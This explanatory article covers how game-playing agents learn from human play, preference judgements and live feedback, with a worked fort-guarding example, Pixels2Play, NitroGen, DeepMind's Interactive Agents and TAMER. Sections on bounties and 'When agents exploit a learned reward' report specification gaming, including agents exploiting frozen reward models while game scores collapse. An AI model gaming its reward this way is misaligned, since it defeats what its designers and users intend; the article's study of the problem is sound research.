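# Game-playing agents that learn with people, and how players direct them

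## What does it mean for a game agent to learn from and play with people?

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a video game or simulated world and chooses actions in it. The best-known ones are opponents. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat professional players at the board game Go, OpenAI Five beat the 2018 world champions of the team game Dota 2 in a 2019 series, and in 2022 Sony presented a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo that matched or outpaced the best human players. Other agents play on the same side as a person. They follow a spoken order, cover a doorway, or drive the way the player asked. People also supply much of what such agents learn from by recording their own play, judging an agent's play, or praising and scolding the agent while it practises.

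Many of these agents use reinforcement learning. In the field's standard textbook, Barto and Sutton define it as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward, where the learner has to try actions to discover which ones bring reward.

### The loop

For example, in a small cooperative game, a human player and an agent hold a fort with one door and one window. The player goes down to the cellar to fetch a key and wants the agent to guard the door against raiders in the meantime. A round lasts ten steps, and then the player comes back up.

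At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the positions of the nearest raider, the player and itself. It then picks an action, which here is to stay, step forward or strike. The game returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Suppose the designer sets the reward to 1 at the end of a round in which no raider came through the door, and to 0 at every other step. One full round is an episode, after which the game resets. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. With a raider two squares away, the policy might give "stay" a probability of 0.8, "strike" 0.15 and "step forward" 0.05.

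*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook chapter that sets out this framework, treats everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the reward calculation. From the agent's side, the human player is also part of the environment, so an agent that trains with one kind of partner and then plays with another has, in effect, changed environments.

The agent trains to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

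G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a win ten steps away is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the start of the round. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. If that policy holds the door in nine rounds out of ten, standing in the doorway at the start has a value of 0.9 × 0.39, or about 0.35. If the agent then steps out after a raider, and its chance of holding the door drops to three in ten with nine steps left, the new position has a value of 0.3 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.13. The reward so far is 0 either way, so the mistake shows up only in the values. This is why most reinforcement-learning methods focus on estimating values.

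*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes several families of methods, including a common one that learns directly from that difference. After each step, the algorithm computes an error, which is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. For the step out of the doorway, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.13 − 0.35, or about −0.23. A negative error makes the agent less likely to take the same action in that situation again, and a positive error makes it more likely. The value estimates start out wrong, and the algorithm uses the same error to improve them. The agent must also keep trying actions that look second-best, because otherwise it can't find out whether one of them is better.

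### Copying, self-play and reward models

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the actions recorded from human players, without using a reward. For the fort, a researcher would record several hundred rounds in which one person guards while another fetches the key, then train a network to predict what the human guard did from each observation. The method is weak in situations the recordings don't cover, and Barto and Sutton point out that it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of every situation the agent will face. If no raider slips past the guards in the recordings, the network has no examples of how to respond when one does.

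In self-play, an agent trains by playing with or against copies of itself, so it always has a partner. If one copy guards while another fetches the key, the same network can learn from both roles, and each round yields twice the experience. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself, while its successor AlphaGo Zero used only self-play. An agent trained only through self-play may become an excellent guard without ever having played with a human key-fetcher.

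A reward model is a network that learns from human judgements to predict how good a stretch of play is. Its predictions serve as the agent's reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which they preferred. The network learned to score the clips so that a bigger gap between two clips' total scores meant a higher predicted probability that the person would choose the higher-scoring one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a later system in which the network takes an observation from the game and outputs one number, the estimated reward. Such a model lets people train an agent towards results that they can recognise but could not produce themselves or write down as a formula.

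### Intent, instruction, feedback and reward

Before going down to the cellar, a player tells the agent, "Guard the door." This situation involves four things that people often confuse when discussing such agents.

The intent is the outcome the player wants, which here is to come back with the key and find no raider inside. The instruction is what the player says or signals, in this case three words that leave out most of the intent. If a raider starts climbing through the window, an agent that stays at the door follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. The same is true if the agent blocks a third teammate who is running for shelter. A human partner would probably stop the raider at the window and let the teammate in without being told.

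Feedback is the person's response to what the agent has done. Najar and Chetouani distinguish it from guidance, which concerns actions the agent has yet to take. They also distinguish evaluative feedback, which only grades an action ("bad"), from corrective feedback, which names the right one ("you should have stayed"). Feedback can easily conflict with instructions. The player has told the agent to guard the door, but comes up the stairs just as it fells a raider far outside the fort, is impressed, and presses the "good" button, which praises the agent for leaving the door. For most of the round the player is in the cellar and gives no feedback, however well or badly the agent guards. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that human feedback can be imprecise and intermittent, and that researchers have had to develop mechanisms to cope with this.

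Reward is the number the algorithm accumulates. Someone has to decide how to convert a person's feedback into reward, and that choice strongly affects what the agent learns. The simplest method adds the person's score to the game's own reward at each step. Suppose the player gives +1 whenever the agent steps back into the doorway and gives nothing while it stands there. An agent that leaves and returns every other step collects praise five times in a ten-step round. One that never leaves collects none, though it did what the player wanted. A different program could treat the same button presses, made at the same moments, as a judgment of only the action just before each press, with no effect on earlier moves. The praise would then give the agent no reason to leave.

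According to Najar and Chetouani, a designer can feed such advice into the reward, the estimated values, the policy, or only the current decision. A shout of "back!" could therefore change the reward the agent accumulates for the rest of its training, or only override its next move.

The reward can also differ from what the designer intended when there is no live feedback. A designer might add a bounty of 0.1 for every raider the agent strikes down, hoping to speed up learning. An agent that stays in the doorway blocks raiders without striking them and still expects a return of 0.35. An agent that chases raiders, strikes one down every second step and holds the door in three rounds out of ten expects about 0.34 from bounties and 0.12 from wins, or 0.46 in all, so training will favour chasing. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a similar warning about chess: an agent rewarded for taking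 pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where an agent earns the stated reward in a way its designer did not want.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) considers the problem solved when a policy behaves as the user intends, and adds that the environment alone does not determine which policy that is. The paper's examples show why a score is not enough to judge success. No human would have recommended AlphaGo's Move 37, which turned the game, or exploiting a bug in a simulator, but the two differ in whether anybody wanted the result.

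### When people can direct an agent

People can direct a game agent both during training and afterward, and two recent systems allow both. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial 3D games from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse. Most of its training data comes from recordings of people playing, together with text instructions, and it takes new instructions in words or pictures as it plays. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes Sony agents for Gran Turismo 7 and the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. Their designers wrote one reward for the task and others for particular styles of doing it. Each style reward has a weight that the user can change after training.

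| When | What a person supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Recordings of play | SIMA Team trained an agent on recorded human play in commercial games |
| Before training | A designed reward | Capobianco and colleagues combined a racing reward with separate ones for saving tyres and fuel |
| During training | Judgements | Christiano and colleagues had people choose between short clips |
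| During training | Live feedback | Najar and Chetouani describe TAMER, a framework that learns to predict a trainer's praise and blame for each action |
| During play | Style settings | A user raises the weight on tyre saving and accepts slower laps |
| During play | Commands | The player says "guard the door" |
| During play | Taking over the controls | The player steers the guard back to the doorway, then lets go |
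| At any time, with no explicit signal | Ordinary behaviour | The player heads for the cellar, and the agent moves to the door unasked |

Different rows often involve different people. Christiano and colleagues used contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description before comparing hundreds or thousands of clips. A player who later teams up with an agent trained this way has had no say in those choices. Style settings, commands and shared controls let the player direct the agent.

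Judgements and live feedback change the network, while a style weight or a command usually leaves it as it is and enters as another input. Capobianco and colleagues append the style weights to the observation, and SIMA Team put the current instruction in the agent's prompt. Player and agent can therefore change course mid-game without any retraining. The designers have to prepare for this in advance, though, since a player can only adjust a style if someone has written a reward for it.

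Style weights also depart from the usual advice about rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends using reward to express what the agent should achieve, not how it should do so. Capobianco and colleagues observe that users often care how an agent does a task, and that the way they want it done varies with circumstances. Their example is a cleaning robot that should work quietly while a baby sleeps and quickly when guests are due. A player in the fort might likewise want the door held quietly on one visit and aggressively on the next.

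The case in the last row is the most demanding for the agent because the player has given it no instructions to follow. One formal treatment is the assistance game, in which the human and the agent share a goal that only the human knows at the start.

### Why games, and what they leave out

An agent that fails at guard duty in a game loses only the round. Researchers can restart from the same saved position, change one thing and try again. The SIMA Team tested their agent on 50 Minecraft tasks, each in 15 different starting configurations, which would be hard to arrange in a real building. Games also run fast and in parallel, which let OpenAI Five accumulate 180 years of Dota 2 experience per day of training. Many games also keep score, and Leike and colleagues say this makes them useful benchmarks, because an Atari score or a Dota 2 winner lets researchers measure which changes to an algorithm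 help. Games also suit research on how players direct agents because, as Capobianco and colleagues mention, designers often build games so that people can play them in different styles.

Some of these advantages disappear once a person joins in. Researchers can't speed up a human partner a thousandfold or erase the partner's memory of the last round. Christiano and colleagues say they trained a reward model because their agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to grade all of it would have been prohibitively expensive. With the model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

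The score also helps only partly. Leike and colleagues observe that most real tasks have no reward function, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. The SIMA Team point out that open-world games such as Minecraft have the same problem, because the game gives no clear reward for most of what a player might want to do. Even in the fort, where winning is well defined, the score doesn't measure whether the agent got in the player's way or shut a friend outside.

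### Commercial teammates

An AI teammate in a commercial game may not use reinforcement learning. Many combine a language model with scripted actions. One well-documented example is PUBG Ally, a partner for the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds. The game's maker, KRAFTON, opened it to players for a two-week public test in June 2026, and KRAFTON's developers described the system in an interview that NVIDIA published. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text. A small language model with two billion parameters processes that text, requests plain-text descriptions of the match from the game engine, and selects the teammate's speech and actions. A behaviour tree, a branching set of rules long used in game programming, then carries out the movement, aiming and shooting, so these actions don't have to wait for the language model.

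The small model learned by distillation, training to reproduce a larger model's grounded, in-character responses. KRAFTON's developers mention no reinforcement learning, but they did collect surveys and play feedback from more than a thousand players, which they used for evaluation criteria and further tuning. Ally stores what it learns from an individual player as notes. One tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a rifle in the game, and from the next match onward Ally found one without being asked.

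## How do agents learn from people's recorded play and from their judgements?

An agent can learn a usable policy from recordings of human play before anyone has written a reward. The recordings also contain habits that few designers would think to specify, such as stepping aside for a teammate in a doorway. Copying has well-known weaknesses, some of which researchers have corrected using people's judgements.

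### Copying, step by step

Behavioural cloning works like this:

1. A person plays while a program saves each screen image with the keys and mouse movements of that moment.
2. A network receives a saved image, often with a few earlier ones, and outputs a probability for each possible action.
3. The training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the action the person really took. If the human guard stayed in the doorway and the network gave "stay" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it gave 0.05, the loss is 3.0.
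4. The program adjusts the network to lower the loss, and repeats this over millions of images.
5. The network plays the game, and its own actions now determine which image it receives next.

In the first four steps, every image comes from a human's game. In the fifth, the agent may step slightly too far out of the doorway and see the fort from an angle the human guard rarely saw. This makes its next prediction less reliable, so its next step may take it further out. Researchers call this build-up of errors compounding error.

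Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step, whatever happened before. The chance that a 100-step run contains no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The effect of an error depends on whether the agent can recover. If it always returns immediately to a familiar situation, a 100-step run contains one bad step on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is bad too, and the average is about 37 bad steps (the match with the 37% is a coincidence). For 200-step runs, which last ten seconds if the agent makes 20 decisions a second, the two averages are 2 and 114. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly triples the average number of bad steps for an agent that can't recover.

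One remedy is to record people correcting the agent's mistakes. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes Pixels2Play, an agent that plays many commercial 3D games from the screen image. A person watched a trained version play and took the controls when it got stuck or behaved strangely, then steered it back to a normal situation and handed back control. Training used only the person's actions from these sessions, so the network learned how to recover without also learning the mistake. These corrections made up less than 1% of the labelled recordings. The idea comes from DAgger, a 2011 method that collects human actions in the situations that the learner's own play leads to.

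A cloned agent can also learn the right action from the wrong clue. In a standard example, a network learns to brake when its own brake light is on, because the two nearly always go together in the recordings. A similar problem arises in games. People hold keys down for many frames, so a network that receives its past actions as input can predict most recorded actions by repeating the last one, making little use of the screen. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on Pixels2Play, reports that the network scored well on the recordings but played poorly until past actions were removed from its input. Removing them had a drawback in Need for Speed, where players may shift into gear at any point in the countdown before a race. Without its action history, the network could not learn that a shift becomes more likely as the countdown goes on.

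The 2026 version again takes its past actions as input. With more data and a small separate network to produce the key presses, it repeated its own past actions much less, and its play looked more human because it held actions over several frames. To check what the network relied on, the researchers replaced some images with images from other scenes in the same game and kept the action history unchanged. Predictions changed more in larger models and in models trained on more data, except when data was very scarce, which shows that the larger models relied more on the screen.

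A good score on recordings can also mislead when the training images differ from those in the live game. Pixels2Play traces part of the gap between test scores and real play to video compression, which affected only the training images, and part to two image-resizing functions whose results looked identical to the eye. Making the two functions match exactly and varying colour, blur and rotation during training narrowed the gap.

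### Where the instructions come from

To learn to follow instructions, an agent needs recordings of play paired with text. A person or a program can write the text before or after the play.

For Pixels2Play, the researchers gave finished recordings to a commercial vision-language model, which processes images and text, and asked it to infer instructions that could have guided the player. Because such models often sample video only about once a second, the prompt asked for goals lasting seconds to minutes, such as "Enter the garage", and ruled out momentary commands such as "turn left". The researchers acknowledge that this means guessing the player's intent from behaviour, and that a stretch of play has no single correct label. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) describes an automatic annotator that writes such labels at three levels: short operations, medium-term goals and long-term strategies.

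In the setter-solver method, one person, the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question, and another, the solver, then carries it out or answers. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) used this method in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, putting pairs of people in the Playhouse, a simulated home full of toys and furniture. Setters sometimes chose tasks and questions freely and sometimes worked from a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something". Each session lasted five minutes, and the setter decided when to give the next instruction.

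Whether an instruction is recorded during play or added afterwards affects what a network can learn about intent. Suppose a human guard in the fort hears "Guard the door" and then runs to the window to stop a raider climbing in. A setter-solver recording pairs the instruction with the trip to the window, so a network can learn that guarding a door may include watching the window. A model that labels the silent video afterwards would more likely write "Fight the raider at the window", which gives the network a good example of a different instruction but doesn't connect the action to guarding the door.

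Labels written after play can be added to any recording of any game, while setter-solver data requires two people at once in a world with a chat channel. Even so, DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that the project collected more than 25 years of real-time interaction with hundreds of participants, though all of it took place in variations of one simulated house.

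Even inferred labels can change what an agent does. Pixels2Play's developers tested it in a maze in Quake, a 1996 shooter, where the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without text, the agent often missed a button, probably because walking past a button looks almost the same in the recordings as pressing it. Adding the instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate substantially at all four model sizes, with five runs per condition. The researchers say the model follows only simple instructions similar to those in its training data.

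### Models trained on thousands of hours of play

The released Pixels2Play recordings contain more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players across over 40 games, or around 600 million pairs of image and action. The researchers trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In a hovercraft game built for testing, the smallest model averaged 41.1 seconds per lap and the largest 36.8. In a simple shooter, the two scored almost the same. In blind comparisons of videos from Doom, Quake and two Roblox games, people preferred the larger models. The paper's abstract describes the best model as competitive with human players, but these tests compare the models only with one another.

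More data helped steadily, with shrinking returns. For the largest model, the loss on unseen recordings followed the curve

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^0.23

where D is the number of training frames, L∞ is a floor that no amount of data removes, and D_c is a constant. Under this formula, each doubling of the data removes about 15% of the loss that remains above the floor.

Paying people to record their play is expensive, and most gameplay video online doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses videos in which players, originally mostly speedrunners, display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed. The researchers trained a network to read these pictures, and it identified button states correctly in 96% of frames. They collected 71,000 hours of such video and kept about 40,000, from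 more than 1,000 games. They dropped stretches in which the player did little, because a model trained on everything too often predicted doing nothing. They also covered the controller picture during training so that the agent couldn't read the button presses from it.

To measure the benefit of this training, the researchers left one game out, then trained the finished model briefly on that game and compared it with an identical network trained on it from scratch. With 30 hours of data from a 3D action role-playing game, the pretrained model's success rate was 52% higher in combat, 25% higher in navigation and 5% higher in tasks specific to that game. These are relative gains, so 52% could mean a rise from 25% to 38%. General skills carried over well, but knowledge of a particular game's rules carried over much less. NitroGen reacts to a single image at a time, so it can't follow instructions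 or plan far ahead.

An older method works on video that shows no controller. Researchers train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action the player took from the images before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action because the later images show what happened next. OpenAI's Minecraft agent VPT (2022) used about 2,000 hours of recordings with known actions and 70,000 hours of web video that an inverse dynamics model had labelled. In the first Pixels2Play paper, a model trained on a tenth of the labelled recordings reached a perplexity of 1.40 on unseen play, and adding automatically labelled video lowered this to 1.08. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a network is choosing between, so 1 is perfect.

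*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) divides the work between two networks. The first, trained on 3,000 hours of Minecraft recordings, takes in video and an optional text prompt and generates further video as a plan. The second turns video into key presses and mouse movements, and needed 140 hours of online play.

*Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026) independently tests two of these models. Malyshau trained a small network, also called Cortex, on the Quake portion of the public Pixels2Play recordings. After a separate network had processed the images, the final training run took 3.3 minutes on one graphics card. NitroGen, Cortex and the smallest Pixels2Play model then each played the first level of Quake for up to two minutes at a time.

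| Model | Recordings used in training | Runs | Got through the opening rooms | Killed at least one enemy | Finished the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 475 hours of Quake | 40 | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| Pixels2Play, 150 million parameters | over 8,300 hours, many games | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, many games | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five runs per model is very few. Malyshau also had to invent a mapping from NitroGen's gamepad to Quake's keyboard, and that mapping had no jump button. Still, neither general model got as far into this level as the small specialist, despite training on far more games, and none of the three finished it. Malyshau considers Cortex's remaining failures consistent with compounding error and recommends collecting targeted corrections.

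Player2, the developer of Pixels2Play, has reported better results. In an undated post, *Pixels2Play V0.3*, the company says that an intermediate version finished the first levels of both Doom and Quake with two brief human interventions in each. In Doom, a person took over for about a second at a time to trigger switches. In Quake, the interventions lasted about three seconds each, and the later one came at 2:03, by which time Malyshau's runs would have ended. The two reports are compatible, because an agent that can play most of a level may still fail to finish it if it gets stuck in one or two places and has never learned how to get out.

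### From comparisons to a reward

Cloning gives every recorded moment equal weight. A guard stands still for most of a round, and the half-second that decides whether a raider gets through counts no more than any other. A reward can give that half-second more weight, and people can provide the reward by judging play.

Most work on learning from comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two clips A and B, let R_A and R_B be the rewards that the reward model predicts, summed over each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

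P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Two clips with equal totals each have a predicted probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A clip that leads by 1 gets 0.73, and one that leads by 3 gets 0.95. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Training lowers −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made, and a tie counts half towards each clip. Only the difference between totals matters, so adding the same amount to every clip's total changes nothing, and researchers have to set the zero point and the scale themselves.

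Christiano and colleagues changed this formula to allow for carelessness by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95 however large the lead. Their system ran three processes at once: the agent practised on the current predicted reward, a program chose new pairs of clips from that practice and sent them to a person, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far. The program picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed. This helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

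On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than those of a program that knew the true reward, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. On most games the agents learned about as well from people as from the program, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score. Each game had only one run with real people, so small differences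 mean little.

The method also worked where no score existed. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The game's score doesn't reward this style of play.

### When agents exploit a learned reward

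A reward model is reliable only for the kinds of play people have judged. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that aren't in the labelled clips, where the model's reward estimates may be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies.

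In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents first to imitate an expert's recorded play and then on a reward model learned from comparisons. These agents outscored agents trained only by imitation in seven of nine games. The recordings helped most in games where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

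The researchers then froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. This didn't help significantly in any game, although a finished model should make learning easier because the agent isn't exposed to the model's early mistakes. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward climbed while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the frozen model wrongly rated highly. This is specification gaming, but the reward was learned rather than written by hand, so a designer can't find the flaw by reading the code.

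The remedy was to keep collecting judgements during training. Once the agent uses an exploit often, it appears in the clips shown to the annotator, who prefers the other clip, and the reward model learns to score the exploit lower. With continued labelling, any exploitation was temporary, and it persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

This result calls for caution because the annotator in most of these experiments was a program that knew the true game score, so it could recognise an exploit whenever one appeared in a clip. A person might be impressed by the same behaviour. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators, agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The labels show that annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agents learned to repeat the promising-looking moves and got no further. Annotators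 in Montezuma's Revenge also penalised deaths, which do not lower the game's score.

### DeepMind's Interactive Agents

DeepMind's 2022 project used both recorded play and people's judgements to train an agent that takes requests from people. The agent first learned to imitate the solvers recorded in the setter-solver sessions. People then acted as setters for the agent. In some sessions, a second person watched, took over when the agent failed, completed the task and handed back control, much as Pixels2Play's annotators did later.

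Next, raters watched recordings of these sessions from the solver's point of view and marked moments of progress or error. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", picking up the duck and entering the bedroom each deserve a positive mark, while picking up something else or wandering into another room deserves a negative one. Raters placed about 14 marks in a five-minute session. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 sessions, and usually one rater judged each session.

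Marks replaced comparisons of whole clips because two open-ended sessions are hard to compare. One may consist of stacking toys in a bedroom and the other of questions about the colour of a sofa. The Interactive Agents Team instead compared earlier and later moments of the same session. Their reward model takes everything seen and said up to time t and outputs one number, the utility U(t). If a rater placed a positive mark between two moments, the model should give the later one a higher utility. The loss for a pair of moments t₁ and t₂, with t₂ the later, depends on the marks between them:

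| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) |
| Only negative | −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) |
| None | C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² |
| Both kinds | The pair is left out |

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so the first two rows apply the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments instead of two clips. The third row keeps the utility steady while nothing notable happens, and the constant C sets how strongly.

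Suppose the utility is 0.2 just before the agent picks up the duck and 1.4 just after. The difference is 1.2, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.2), or about 0.77, to a person preferring the later moment. If the rater placed a positive mark there, the loss is 0.26. If the rater marked an error, perhaps because the setter had asked for a different duck, the loss is 1.46 and training lowers the later utility relative to the earlier one.

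The team also had to make the model compare behaviour with the words. During training, they turned a third of cases into false examples by swapping in an instruction from another session or shuffling the solver's replies. If the instruction was about a boat, for example, a solver that handles a duck skilfully counts as failing.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

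In the example, the agent earns 1.2 for picking up the duck. If it drops the duck and the utility falls back to 0.2, it loses that 1.2. Without discounting, the rewards over a session add up to the final utility minus the initial one. An agent therefore can't increase its total reward by undoing and redoing the same progress, as the guard in the fort could when it kept leaving the doorway to collect praise for coming back. The team discounted later rewards with γ = 0.96, which slightly favours gains that come before losses, but not enough to matter here. Picking up and dropping the duck forever would be worth about 0.61, while picking it up once and keeping it is worth 1.2.

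To let the agent practise without a live partner, the team reused old sessions. The program restored the Playhouse to its state at the start of a recorded session and replayed the human setter's words and movements, while the agent acted freely and the reward model scored it. The agent also kept cloning human recordings during this training. A recorded setter can't react, so if the agent asks "The white or the red one?", it gets no answer unless the original solver happened to ask the same thing. The team also trained an imitation of human setters to give live instructions. Agents that practised with it did as well with real people as those that practised on replays, but worse on a set of deliberately hard requests.

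For the live test, new human setters worked with the agents in five-minute sessions, gave 3.5 instructions on average and judged whether the agent had carried out each one. The agent trained on both recordings and judgements succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 92% of the human success rate in some places and 93% in others, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent trained only by cloning did significantly worse and took longer. In a separate test, where people scored recorded attempts at 162 difficult requests, the agent trained with judgements also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

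The team then repeated the cycle on a single task, building towers. They collected 55,000 sessions with the cloned agent, had raters mark them, and trained a new reward model and a new agent. They did the same with 66,000 sessions of the new agent's play. According to DeepMind, success rose from 28% for the cloned agent to 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for people. Fresh judgements of the agent's latest play helped here too, this time from human raters. However, the gain is for one kind of task and took more than 120,000 sessions.

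The method improved performance on movement tasks more than on answering questions. The team also pointed out a weakness in the marks. Raters judge what they can see at the moment, and every mark counts the same, so an agent may avoid an action that usually looks like a mistake even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, to put the duck on a full shelf, the agent may first have to take something else down, but under the raters' guidelines, picking up any other object earns a negative mark.

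## Can a player train an agent live, while it plays?

People who can't program have taught agents simple games in about fifteen minutes, using one key for praise and another for blame. A live trainer judges play as it happens, and the agent starts to change while the trainer is still watching, whereas DeepMind's raters judged recordings of finished sessions. Most of the evidence comes from small games and from trainers who had nothing else to do.

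### Sparse, late and inconsistent

An agent makes far more decisions than a person can judge. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling gave about one signal for every 25 decisions. Silence is hard to interpret because the trainer may approve, have looked away or have given up.

Feedback also comes late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The Bowling trainers took longer, usually two to four seconds after the throw, because they waited to see how many pins fell. That agent made about 20 decisions a second, so it could make as many as 80 between the throw and the praise for it.

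Trainers also change their standards. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) compared near-identical moments from different points in one training session and found that the same person rated them very differently. They suggest that people first reward any sign of trying and later expect results. They also consider constant supervision too costly and time-consuming to sustain.

### TAMER: how good was the action?

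*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which treats a press of the praise button as an estimate of how good an action was. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

A TAMER agent doesn't add up future praise. Knox and Stone reason that a person who calls an action good has already considered where it leads, so the agent doesn't have to. Ignoring future praise also removes the guard's incentive to keep leaving the doorway to collect praise for coming back.

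To deal with delay, TAMER divides each press among recent decisions. The designer chooses a curve f(x) for how likely a delay of x seconds is. The credit cᵢ of a decision is the area under that curve over the time the decision lasted, which is the probability that the trainer meant that decision. In the simplest version, where the agent stores one number for each pairing of situation and action, the update is

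error = h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) ← Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + α × error × cᵢ

Here h is the feedback, such as +1 for praise, and α is a step size. If nobody presses anything, nothing changes.

Suppose the guard decides once a second. It waits in the doorway, strikes a raider, waits again, and has begun to step out when the player's praise for the strike arrives. The designer assumes, as Warnell and colleagues did, that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds is equally likely. A decision that lasted a full second inside this window gets 1/3.8 of the credit, or 0.26. The latest one gets 0.8/3.8, or 0.21, because nobody reacts within 0.2 seconds. With α = 0.5, the predictions change like this:

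| Decision | Seconds before the press | Credit | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, raider approaching | 3 to 4 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Strike | 2 to 3 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Wait, raider down | 1 to 2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Step out | 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The error is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. The prediction for stepping out rises almost as much as the one for the strike, although the player never meant to praise stepping out. A single press isn't enough to tell which action the player meant to praise. Over many presses, the strike regularly comes shortly before praise and stepping out doesn't, so the prediction for the strike becomes higher.

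The shape of the delay curve matters a good deal. Knox and Stone suggested a curve that peaks well under a second and gives only about 1% of the credit to decisions more than two seconds old, while the flat curve gives those decisions 53%. The flat curve worked better in Bowling because the throw was usually more than two seconds old.

### What TAMER agents learned

Nine people trained Knox and Stone's agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback. Knox and Stone told the trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, more than any earlier method at that stage. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. A genetic algorithm eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but it needed 3,000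 games and learned nothing in the first 500.

The other test was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. Nineteen people trained agents, which made a decision about every 150 milliseconds. Over the first five attempts, these agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm tuned for 20 attempts. The algorithm then caught up.

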